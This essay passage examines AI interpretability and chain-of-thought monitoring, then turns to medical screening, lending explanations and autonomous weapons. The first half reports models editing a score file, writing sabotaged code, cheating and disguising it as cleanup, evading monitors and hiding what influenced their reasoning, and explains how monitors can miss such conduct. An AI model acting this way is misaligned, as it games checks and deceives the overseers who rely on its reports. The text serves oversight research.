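Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and answers 8. The word "spider" appears in the lens's output, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6. When they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. The lens had therefore identified patterns the model was using.

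A third test shows that the lens misses part of how a model does a task. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then called the language French and, when asked for an author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. An auditor may therefore change what a model reports about its task without changing how it does the task.

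Anthropic estimates that the patterns visible to the lens make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. With these patterns removed, Claude still answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning almost disappeared. The lens should therefore show more of a harmful plan with several steps than of a harmful habit. Gurnee and colleagues report that the basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and that its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

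### What audits have found

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit errors in the program that scores answers during training, then gave it to four teams without telling them this. Three teams discovered the objective. The fourth could talk to the model but did not have its weights or training data.

Amodei writes that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but there were only four teams, and the successful ones could also search the training data, so the tools may not fully explain their success. The teams also knew there was a problem to find, whereas the auditor of a new model doesn't know whether there is one.

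The Jacobian lens has since produced similar results. In a model that researchers had trained to write subtly sabotaged code, the lens showed the words "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even on ordinary coding requests where the model's output looked unremarkable. It showed no such words in an unmodified model.

Anthropic also describes a fault that nobody had planted, found in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Someone asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". When it decided to make the edit, the lens showed "realistic", which Anthropic takes as a probable sign that the model meant the false data to look plausible. That reading is reasonable, but a single word can be interpreted in many ways. A log of the edits would also have exposed this fault.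 The lens may be more useful for faults that leave no such record, or as an early warning.

In another case, reading a model's activations changed how a test result should be interpreted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in a scenario staged to tempt it, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This is a good reason to trust the original result less, and the model's original answers could not have revealed it. It doesn't prove that the model had behaved well only because it recognised the test, since suppressing patterns can disturb a model in other ways.

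*J-Space* (2026), a commentary on the research, points out in a somewhat weary tone that researchers have claimed to read the minds of language models several times before. For oversight, the important thing is how often a tool misses a fault and how often it raises a false alarm, and a handful of striking cases cannot establish either rate.

Anthropic has also used the lens to design a new kind of training. Researchers taught a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing them largely undid the improvement, so they seem to have contributed to it. But an auditor may learn less from finding "honest" in a model trained this way than in one that wasn't.

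### Amodei and Nanda

Amodei's main argument for this research is that developers cannot fully limit a model's behaviour without knowing what produces it. They can add filters against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, but they cannot tell which jailbreaks exist before finding them. Detecting deception is even harder, and he compares questioning a possibly deceptive model to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is clearly unreliable.

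Amodei hopes for the equivalent of an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, and he would bet on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic aims for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei worries that this could be too late, because he thought extremely capable systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Auto GCAS is a partial counterexample to Amodei's argument, since its designers limited an aircraft without knowing anything about the pilot's brain. But they could define the harm they wanted to prevent, which was hitting the ground. The argument is stronger for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance all the harmful things it might do. Even so, a tool that detected most problems would meet Amodei's 2027 goal and still miss some, possibly including the worst.

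Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in May 2025 that neither studying a model's internals nor observing its behavior is likely to give highly reliable safeguards for systems far more capable than people. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to get such safeguards. He accepts that a deceptive model could say whatever its overseers want to hear. But he thinks researchers can also misread a model's internals, because concepts overlap, the tools make errors, and researchers cannot tell how much they have missed. More generally, he doubts that anyone can be very confident about a complex property of a complex system in unforeseeable situations.

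Nanda would combine several imperfect methods instead. Overseers could read the chain of thought, compare the answers that many copies of a model give to the same question, and examine activations. As with a car's two perception systems, this helps most if the methods fail on different occasions. He acknowledges that a breakthrough, perhaps by AI systems doing the research, could change his mind.

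A defender of Amodei might reply that activations should be more reliable evidence than answers, because companies work hard to make a model's answers look friendly but hardly ever train its activations to look good. That is probably true today, but it may become less true as companies use internal readings to decide which models to release, because a model whose faults do not appear in those readings is more likely to pass.

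Nanda's team has acted on his doubts. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at recognising unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests, and it cut back its work on the autoencoders. That December it announced a turn to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team would choose a concrete safety problem, measure progress on it, and try the simplest method first, rather than try to reverse-engineer a whole network. Anthropic's work on the Jacobian lens suggests that exploring a network's structure can still produce useful tools. But Anthropic calls the lens imperfect, and the results so far are closer to Nanda's useful extra layer than to Amodei's scan.

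### Why a chain of thought can be revealing

People can read a chain of thought without special tools, and another AI model can read far more of them than any person could. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a chain of thought may reveal misbehaviour: some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, and models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to.

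Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, a type of network in which information moves upward through layers and can return to the lower ones only through the tokens the model writes. This is why they need to write during long calculations. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of a calculation, it can take at most 100 steps that depend on one another without writing anything. For a task with 300 such steps, it must write down intermediate results at least twice, and a monitor can look for them in the text. The model could in theory write them in a private code, but it has learned from human text and normally uses ordinary language.

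The training of reasoning models also helps, because developers reward the final answer and mostly leave the reasoning alone, so the model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look good. Models have therefore written things like "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that GPT-4o could effectively monitor the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, for cheating on coding tasks. They also warn that training a model to avoid incriminating reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions instead.

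### What models leave out

Researchers often test chains of thought with hints. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, where C is a random option the model did not choose. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

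A model's written reasoning often leaves out something that influenced its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested models with several kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned a hint it had relied on in only 25% of cases, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. They also trained models on questions where following an improper hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints almost every time, but in most of these settings their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

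*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a model's stated reasoning is not false just because it omits a hint. A hint that a professor favors answer C, for example, might lead the model to take C more seriously, find a real argument for it, and answer accordingly. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect, so searching for the word "professor" is a poor test of whether the stated reasoning is accurate. The experiments used fairly small models, but the distinction between omitting a hint and giving false reasoning is sound.

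A lending model's stated reasons for refusing an applicant may be genuine even if his surname led it to look harder for them, so an overseer who reads only those reasons could miss the surname's improper influence. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability because a chain of thought can seem faithful but be hard to monitor if it leaves out an important factor. Other researchers have tested faithfulness by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rephrasing it. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning.

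Most of these tests use simple questions, which models can answer without writing out their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that such tests can't distinguish reasoning a model has to write down from reasoning it only tends to write down. The low rates for hints may therefore understate how much a chain of thought reveals about a long, difficult task.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, presents a broader set of tests built for OpenAI. The tests measure how well a second model, the monitor, can infer facts about the first model's behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced it, which method it used to solve a problem, or whether it cheated. The score is the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases it doesn't flag, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

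OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers in almost all of 24 test environments. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. One exception was a test of whether models change their moral judgments to please a user, in which the reasoning revealed very little. OpenAI also found that two of its large training runs had not made the models noticeably harder to monitor, though it warned that larger runs might.

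OpenAI found that developers can sometimes make a model's reasoning easier to monitor by using a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can roughly match the larger one's performance, but it then costs more to run or does slightly worse. OpenAI calls this a monitorability tax.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. The group includes Nanda and other researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak welcomed the fact that all three companies now discuss monitorability in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

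### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

One of those reports, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, shows that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. A monitor also performed worse on Astra than on Sol when it could see everything the model wrote and did. Only a monitor restricted to actions and final answers performed better on Astra, partly because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them.

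Most of the decline occurs because Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty, so they leave out evidence the monitor needs. In several tests the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares longer chains of equal length, but in others it remains. For example, when a patient's opinion shifts Astra's answers to health questions, its reasoning gives what looks like an independent justification. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, Astra often describes its workaround as ordinary code cleanup, while Sol more openly describes its own as bypassing a rule. OpenAI does not regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment.

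When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also reports that Astra follows safety restrictions more often than Sol, which is part of the company's case for releasing Astra.

OpenAI concludes that Astra has both less need and less tendency to write out its reasoning. These are the two things Korbak and colleagues thought made monitoring possible. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes the broader trend. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of Korbak's co-authors, says the company's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes:

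- Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages.
- Models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning at all.

The last cause is the hardest to address because it comes with ordinary progress. A developer can choose not to grade the chain of thought, but that won't make a model write out steps it no longer needs.

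The network's design could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once before writing a token. In the earlier example, three passes through 100 layers would complete all 300 steps without writing anything down. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The safety experts Fortune spoke to were more worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read the reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

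OpenAI is now looking at ways to reverse the decline and at monitors that read activations, which would combine the two approaches in this section. It has promised not to accept further decline beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations. Outsiders will find this promise hard to check until they know the limit.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

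Even an excellent detector can be hard to use when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose a company runs one on a million transcripts of its model's work, ten of which are bad. The detector catches 95% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It will catch nine or ten of the bad transcripts and flag about 10,000 good ones. In general, the chance that a flagged transcript is bad is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

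where r is the share of bad transcripts the detector catches, f is the share of good ones it flags, and p is the share of all transcripts that are bad. Here the chance is about one in 1,050. At five minutes each, reviewing the flagged transcripts would take more than 800 hours, and the reviewer would be as tempted as the border officer to dismiss every flag unread. On OpenAI's kind of score, this detector would get 0.94 out of 1. For half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only about one good transcript in 100,000.

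A second detector with the same error rates, but whose mistakes were independent of the first's, would reduce the false alarms from 10,000 to about 100 while still flagging nine of the ten bad transcripts. But if both detectors react to any mention of fraud, they will both flag the same accountant's homework. False alarms also matter less when nobody has to review them. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if having the model try again is cheap. Rerunning 10,000 tasks out of a million would add about 1% to the computing bill.

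These difficulties concern faults that do occur in the transcripts. Showing that a model has no serious fault is harder, because no number of clean examples can fully rule one out. A single example, such as the score file that Claude Opus 4.6 edited, is enough to establish a fault, and anyone can look at it. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the lens has checked only part of the network, on only some inputs, for concepts the lens can express. Korbak and colleagues argue similarly that, for tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning, monitoring may catch some misbehaviour, but a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

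The proofs for ACAS Xu ruled out some forbidden advice. But its networks have only 300 units each, and its engineers could define the forbidden advice in numbers, which nobody can yet do for deception.

The auditor also has to know that her tool would have found a fault if there had been one. She can test it on models with planted faults, as Marks and colleagues tested their teams. If it finds the fault in all ten models, she can be 95% confident only that it catches at least 74% of such faults. Faults that nobody planted may also look different from planted ones. A company therefore has a good reason to delay a release if it sees "fraud" in the lens, but it still needs other grounds for going ahead if it sees nothing.

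## Medical and credit decisions

A hospital can gather evidence for using an opaque network without looking inside it, by following its patients and counting the cancers that screening missed. A lender can also count defaults, but American and European law require it to tell refused applicants why they were refused. Both systems judge individuals and may be equally opaque, but a patient mainly wants the judgment to be right, while a refused applicant may want to dispute it, and good average results don't help her do that.

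### A trial in Swedish breast screening

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether a neural network could replace some of the second readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software, Transpara, as a convolutional network, a type that applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image. Transpara gave each examination a score of up to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

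Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. Screening missed some of these tumours, and others grew afterwards. The interval cancer rate is a stricter measure than the number of tumours found, which a program can increase by flagging harmless ones.

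Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
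|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women it cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so it would succeed if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the usual one. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore succeeded, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. At the unfavourable end of that range, using AI would add about 17 interval cancers among 53,000 women. A health authority has to weigh that possibility against a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

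*Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an interim safety check that the researchers made on the first 80,033 women. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. With this check, the researchers could have caught a harmful drop in detection before the trial ended.

The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit. The rates in the table imply about 75 more cancers found at screening in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of that gap, and later screening would presumably have found many of the other tumours. Some might never have harmed the woman, yet the sensitivity figure counts them as successes. The position paper treats the extra detections as a benefit because most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible,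 but results from later screening rounds, and eventually data on deaths, would be better evidence.

Nobody had to explain how the network scores a scan, which fits London's argument that checked accuracy can matter more than explanation. But the trial supports only a particular arrangement, in which a radiologist read every mammogram with version 1.7 of the software. In a retrospective comparison, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The two versions did about equally well on interval cancers. Version 2.1 looks better, but a hospital that installs it is relying on an inference from the trial of version 1.7.

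### Advice a doctor can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software like Transpara as a medical device. A law of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that exempt software must

- not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings
- work from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines
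- support or provide recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient
- let her "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A program that uses a kidney patient's diagnosis and test results to list treatments from published guidelines can qualify, but one that reads mammograms cannot, however well it explains its results, because it analyses images.

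To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how it developed and validated the software, which patients the data came from, and how well the software performed in clinical studies. The output should also show which values in the patient's data are missing or unexpected. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the software is.

A maker could supply most of this for a neural network. But a doctor who knows that a network was right in 90% of validation cases still can't tell why it recommends dialysis for her patient. The FDA comes closer to addressing this when it says it helps to see how the software's logic applied to the patient, for example which of the patient's results met which criterion in a guideline. A program that follows guidelines can show this exactly, whereas the maker of a network would usually have to add a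 post-hoc explanation.

The FDA does not think independent review works when a decision is urgent, because the doctor is unlikely to have enough time. It adds that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may avoid the device requirements, but not if it predicts trouble in the next 24 hours.

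The FDA allows programs that give doctors urgent advice, but it regulates them as devices and can require their makers to provide evidence that they are safe and effective. Under this rule, a doctor's own check and evidence gathered beforehand can partly substitute for each other. This seems right, because a doctor with no time to check the advice has to depend on someone else having tested the program.

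The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA still considers such software a device, but it no longer intends to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. DLA Piper (2026) notes that this exception does not cover software that makes time-sensitive risk predictions, analyzes certain images, or uses inputs that nobody can verify from well-accepted sources. For example, a program may turn a radiologist's written findings into a report with a suggested diagnosis, but a program that examines the scan itself remains an FDA-regulated device.

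The revision also changed the reason for the rule on urgent decisions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA moved its discussion of time pressure from the condition about supporting a professional's decision to the one about independent review. The new reasoning is clearer, since urgent advice is still a recommendation even if nobody has time to check it. Covington sees no change in the overall approach and notes that the FDA still hasn't said which decisions are time-critical. According to National Law Review (2026), the term could cover many health care settings.

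The rule's main weakness is that it relies on doctors to catch mistakes, which clinicians have often failed to do in experiments. The FDA says only that developers may sometimes need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation.

### The American duty to give reasons

American lenders had to give reasons for denying credit long before they used neural networks. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the act's 1976 amendments. Lawmakers expected people to benefit from learning, for example, that a recent change of job had counted against them, instead of hearing only that they did not meet the lender's standards.

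Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that the lender cannot simply say the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It doesn't require a particular number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

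A lender's duty to give reasons does not include explaining how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may list "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. The lender must give the real reason, such as the age of her car, even if its connection with repayment is unclear. The same rule applies to human loan officers, whose stated reasons must come from the facts they reviewed, so it does not hold opaque models to a stricter standard than people.

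The CFPB issued two circulars that applied the duty to AI. The first, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported, said that lenders may not use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The second, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), gave examples of reasons that were probably too vague: "insufficient projected income" when a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, and "purchasing history" when a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped.

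CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty remains, because it comes from the act and the regulation, but lenders lost the regulator's most explicit statement that opacity does not excuse them from it. *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade column by the head of a risk-management company, reports that the CFPB issued a new circular to the same effect in May 2026. That report is second-hand, but lenders can reach the same conclusion from the regulation.

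A rule that took effect in July 2026 may increase the importance of the reasons lenders give applicants for refusing credit. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule removes the "effects test", which let people challenge a lending practice for its effect on a group, whatever the lender intended. The rule's other main changes concern credit programmes for particular groups and lenders discouraging people from applying, not refusal notices. Under Regulation B, refused applicants can therefore rely less on statistics about other people and depend more on the reasons in their own letters.

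### Which reason is the principal one

Even a scorecard that anyone can read doesn't determine which reason for a denial is the principal one. Under the official interpretation, a lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with either the average among people who only just passed or the average among all applicants. The two comparisons can give different reasons, both accurate. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for income and 10 for length of residence. If those who just passed averaged 35 and 15, she falls furthest short on income. If all applicants averaged 28 and 20, she falls furthest short on residence.

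Opaque models usually have no such points to compare, so developers often use Shapley values. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the method begins with a starting case and changes one fact at a time to match the applicant's. It credits each fact with the resulting change in the output, averaged over every order in which the facts could change.

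Suppose a model refuses people only when their income is low and their account is new, and it refuses Ana, who has both. The starting case is someone with a good income and an old account, whom the model approves. If income changes first, nothing happens, and the new account then brings about the refusal and takes all the blame. If the account changes first, low income takes all the blame. Each fact therefore gets

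½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½

Another model might refuse people when either fact is true. Whichever fact changes first then brings about the refusal, and the other adds nothing, so each again gets half the blame. Ana would receive identical Shapley values from two models that call for different advice:

| | Refuses if both are true | Refuses if either is true |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
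| Ana raises her income | Approved | Refused |
| Ana waits until her account is older | Approved | Refused |
| Ana does both | Approved | Approved |

The split also depends on the starting case. Many developers start from the mix of all applicants instead of a single person. Suppose 30% of applicants have low incomes and 10% have new accounts, independently of each other. Under the first model, the chance of refusal is 3% for a random applicant, 10% for one with a low income, 30% for one with a new account, and 100% for Ana. The Shapley value is then 0.585 for her new account and 0.385 for her low income. The new account gets 60% of the total because new accounts are rarer than low incomes, although changing either fact would reverse the decision.

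An honest notice from the first lender would read something like this:

> We refused your application because your income is below $2,000 a month and your account is less than six months old. We would have approved it if just one of these had applied.

American law would probably accept the words "income" and "length of time account open". They are accurate, but Ana cannot tell from them whether she has to change one fact or both. She can tell from the longer notice. It also helps her if the lender has made a mistake, such as overlooking an older account, because she knows that correcting the record would be enough.

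The lender needs no mechanistic knowledge to write this notice. It can change each fact, run the model again, and see whether the decision changes. Rudin's objection that a post-hoc explanation may not match the model has little force once the lender has tested the explanation on the model itself. But the test does not show whether it is fair or sensible to count a new account against Ana, or whether the lender will still use the same model next year.

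Larger models also let the lender choose which reasons to give a rejected applicant. Twenty yes-or-no facts have about a million combinations. A computer can try them all to find which would reverse the decision, but a notice can mention only a few of those, and a lender might leave out the most embarrassing. It could tell an applicant to raise his income when a different postcode would also have reversed the decision. A regulator with access to the model could look for such omissions by trying the combinations itself.

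### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about a similar refusal. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and CK thought she had not received it.

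In case C-203/22, the court held that the company must explain to CK, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A formula would have ended the secrecy Burrell describes, but it would not have helped CK contest the refusal. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. Ana's notice gives similar information.

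A company also cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's in each case. This is a sensible compromise, because a judge can check an explanation against the model without revealing the model to competitors or fraudsters.

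The European right is narrower than the American duty in that it covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The court had partly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A scoring company therefore can't avoid the duty just because another firm sends the refusal. Europeans have to ask for this information, whereas an American lender has to send a notice without being asked. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where the existing European right does not.

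### What supervisors ask of banks

Bank supervisors worry about losses to the bank, which may run short of capital if a model underestimates how many borrowers will default. Under American guidance from 2011, banks should examine whether a model's design is sound, monitor it in use, and compare its predictions with outcomes. People who did not develop the model should also be able to challenge it. If the model is an opaque network, examining its design is much harder than monitoring it or comparing its predictions with outcomes.

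American banking agencies have since revised their model risk guidance, and Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* describes the new version as more flexible and principles-based. State supervisors released a resource in September 2026 to help their examiners assess AI, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor.

In *Managing explanations* (2025), Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, point out that authorities wrote most of this guidance before advanced AI models were common. Methods for explaining those models can be inaccurate or unstable, so a bank may struggle to comply even if its model predicts well. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest letting banks use less explainable models that perform better, provided they assess the risks and add safeguards.

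One proposal for models that determine how much capital a bank must hold is to restrict complex AI to certain kinds of loan or set a floor under its results. Suppose a standard formula requires €100 million of capital and the floor is 70%. The bank must then hold at least €70 million, even if its network calculates that €50 million is enough. The floor limits the damage from a wrong model, much as a monitor limits an aircraft, without requiring anyone to understand the network.

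That trade may be reasonable for a bank's loans as a whole, but the bank still has its duty to Ana. American law requires the notice even when a model is more accurate.

A lender also learns less from outcomes than the Swedish researchers did. They could count cancers among women whose scans had looked clear, but a lender normally finds out who repays only among people it has approved. If it approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and 5% of them default, it still has no direct evidence of how many of the other 3,000 would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of the 3,000 to find out, but it would lose money on those who defaulted. A refused applicant who knows the reason and can correct a wrong fact may expose an error that the lender would never find in its own records.

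### When medicine owes reasons

A patient sometimes needs reasons, most obviously when she must consent to treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a 2015 case about the risks of childbirth, the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives. Much of this information can come from evidence about groups, such as how often an operation succeeds for similar patients. But suppose a program recommends surgery for throat cancer because surgery gives the best chance of survival, while the patient would accept a slightly lower chance to keep her voice. She needs to know which goal the recommendation was based on, though she doesn't need an explanation of the program's weights.

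A woman who develops an interval cancer may want to know whether someone made a mistake in her case, which the MASAI results can't show. A record of the software's score, the number of radiologists who read her scan, and what they saw might help. A hospital can keep this record even for a completely opaque network, because the record doesn't have to explain the score.

Patients are most like loan applicants when they compete for something scarce. Since 2018, the British scheme for allocating livers from deceased donors has used a score that estimates how much longer a patient would live with a transplant, counting only the next five years. Critics object that this disadvantages younger patients, who might gain decades of life beyond that limit. Because she knows what the score measures, a patient of 30 can argue that it measures the wrong benefit. Evidence that the scheme saves lives overall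 would not answer her objection.

An insurer that stops paying for care is even more like a lender. In 2024, the agency that runs Medicare, the American health programme mainly for older people, told private insurers in the programme that they may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They may not end care based on that prediction alone, and must consider the patient's own condition. If the software predicts 17 days and she still can't walk on the 18th, its accuracy for other patients doesn't justify ending her care. Her doctor can dispute the decision if the insurer says which facts about her recovery it relied on.

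## Autonomous weapons

Some people want to ban autonomous weapons that are too opaque because nobody can undo a mistaken strike, whereas an insurer can resume payments when a doctor proves it wrong. Neither medicine nor lending bans systems for being too opaque.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that some of these weapons do not use AI, and that many military drones are not autonomous, because a person flies them and chooses their targets.

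### The Red Cross argument

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also wants them to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the types of target, the duration and area of use, and the situations in which armies may use them.

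The argument for banning unpredictable weapons starts from the laws of war, which bind states and people rather than machines. Before an attack, a commander must distinguish military targets from civilians, judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. To do this, she must predict what the attack will do. *Operationalising human control*, an article published by Grounded Curiosity, adds that soldiers can limit a weapon's effects only if they can reasonably predict how it will function.

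A commander who fires a guided missile at a bridge judges the effects of striking one target at a known time. With an autonomous weapon, she is uncertain which target it will strike, when and where (ICRC, 2019), so she must judge the effects of every attack it might make. Machine learning makes this harder because image recognition can fail in unpredictable ways. If she cannot predict the effects well enough to judge them, she cannot lawfully launch the weapon.

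This is a strong argument for requiring predictable effects, but it doesn't show that the commander must know how the weapon works inside. An anti-personnel mine is mechanically simple enough for any engineer to explain completely, but its effects are unpredictable because nobody knows who will step on it.

The ICRC (2026) has since widened its wording to cover weapons whose "functioning and effects" people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. A strict reading could prohibit any weapon that relies on a large neural network. The ICRC presumably takes "sufficiently" to mean well enough for the commander to make legal judgments, in which case the scope of the prohibition depends largely on how much testing counts as sufficient.

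War gives a special reason to want more than test results, because an enemy will look for conditions that the testers missed. The Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure. Knowing what a weapon responds to could help its designers find the missed conditions before an enemy does.

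### Prediction, explanation and responsibility

The ICRC's formula combines questions that different people ask at different times. Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a bus.

| Question | Who asks it | What helps to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What would the weapon do here? | The commander, before launch | Error rates in similar conditions, and knowledge of who is in the area |
| Why did it hit the bus? | An investigator, afterwards | Sensor recordings, logs and further tests on the recorded images |
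| Who must answer for it? | A court or a superior officer | Who authorised the attack, what they knew and what limits they set |

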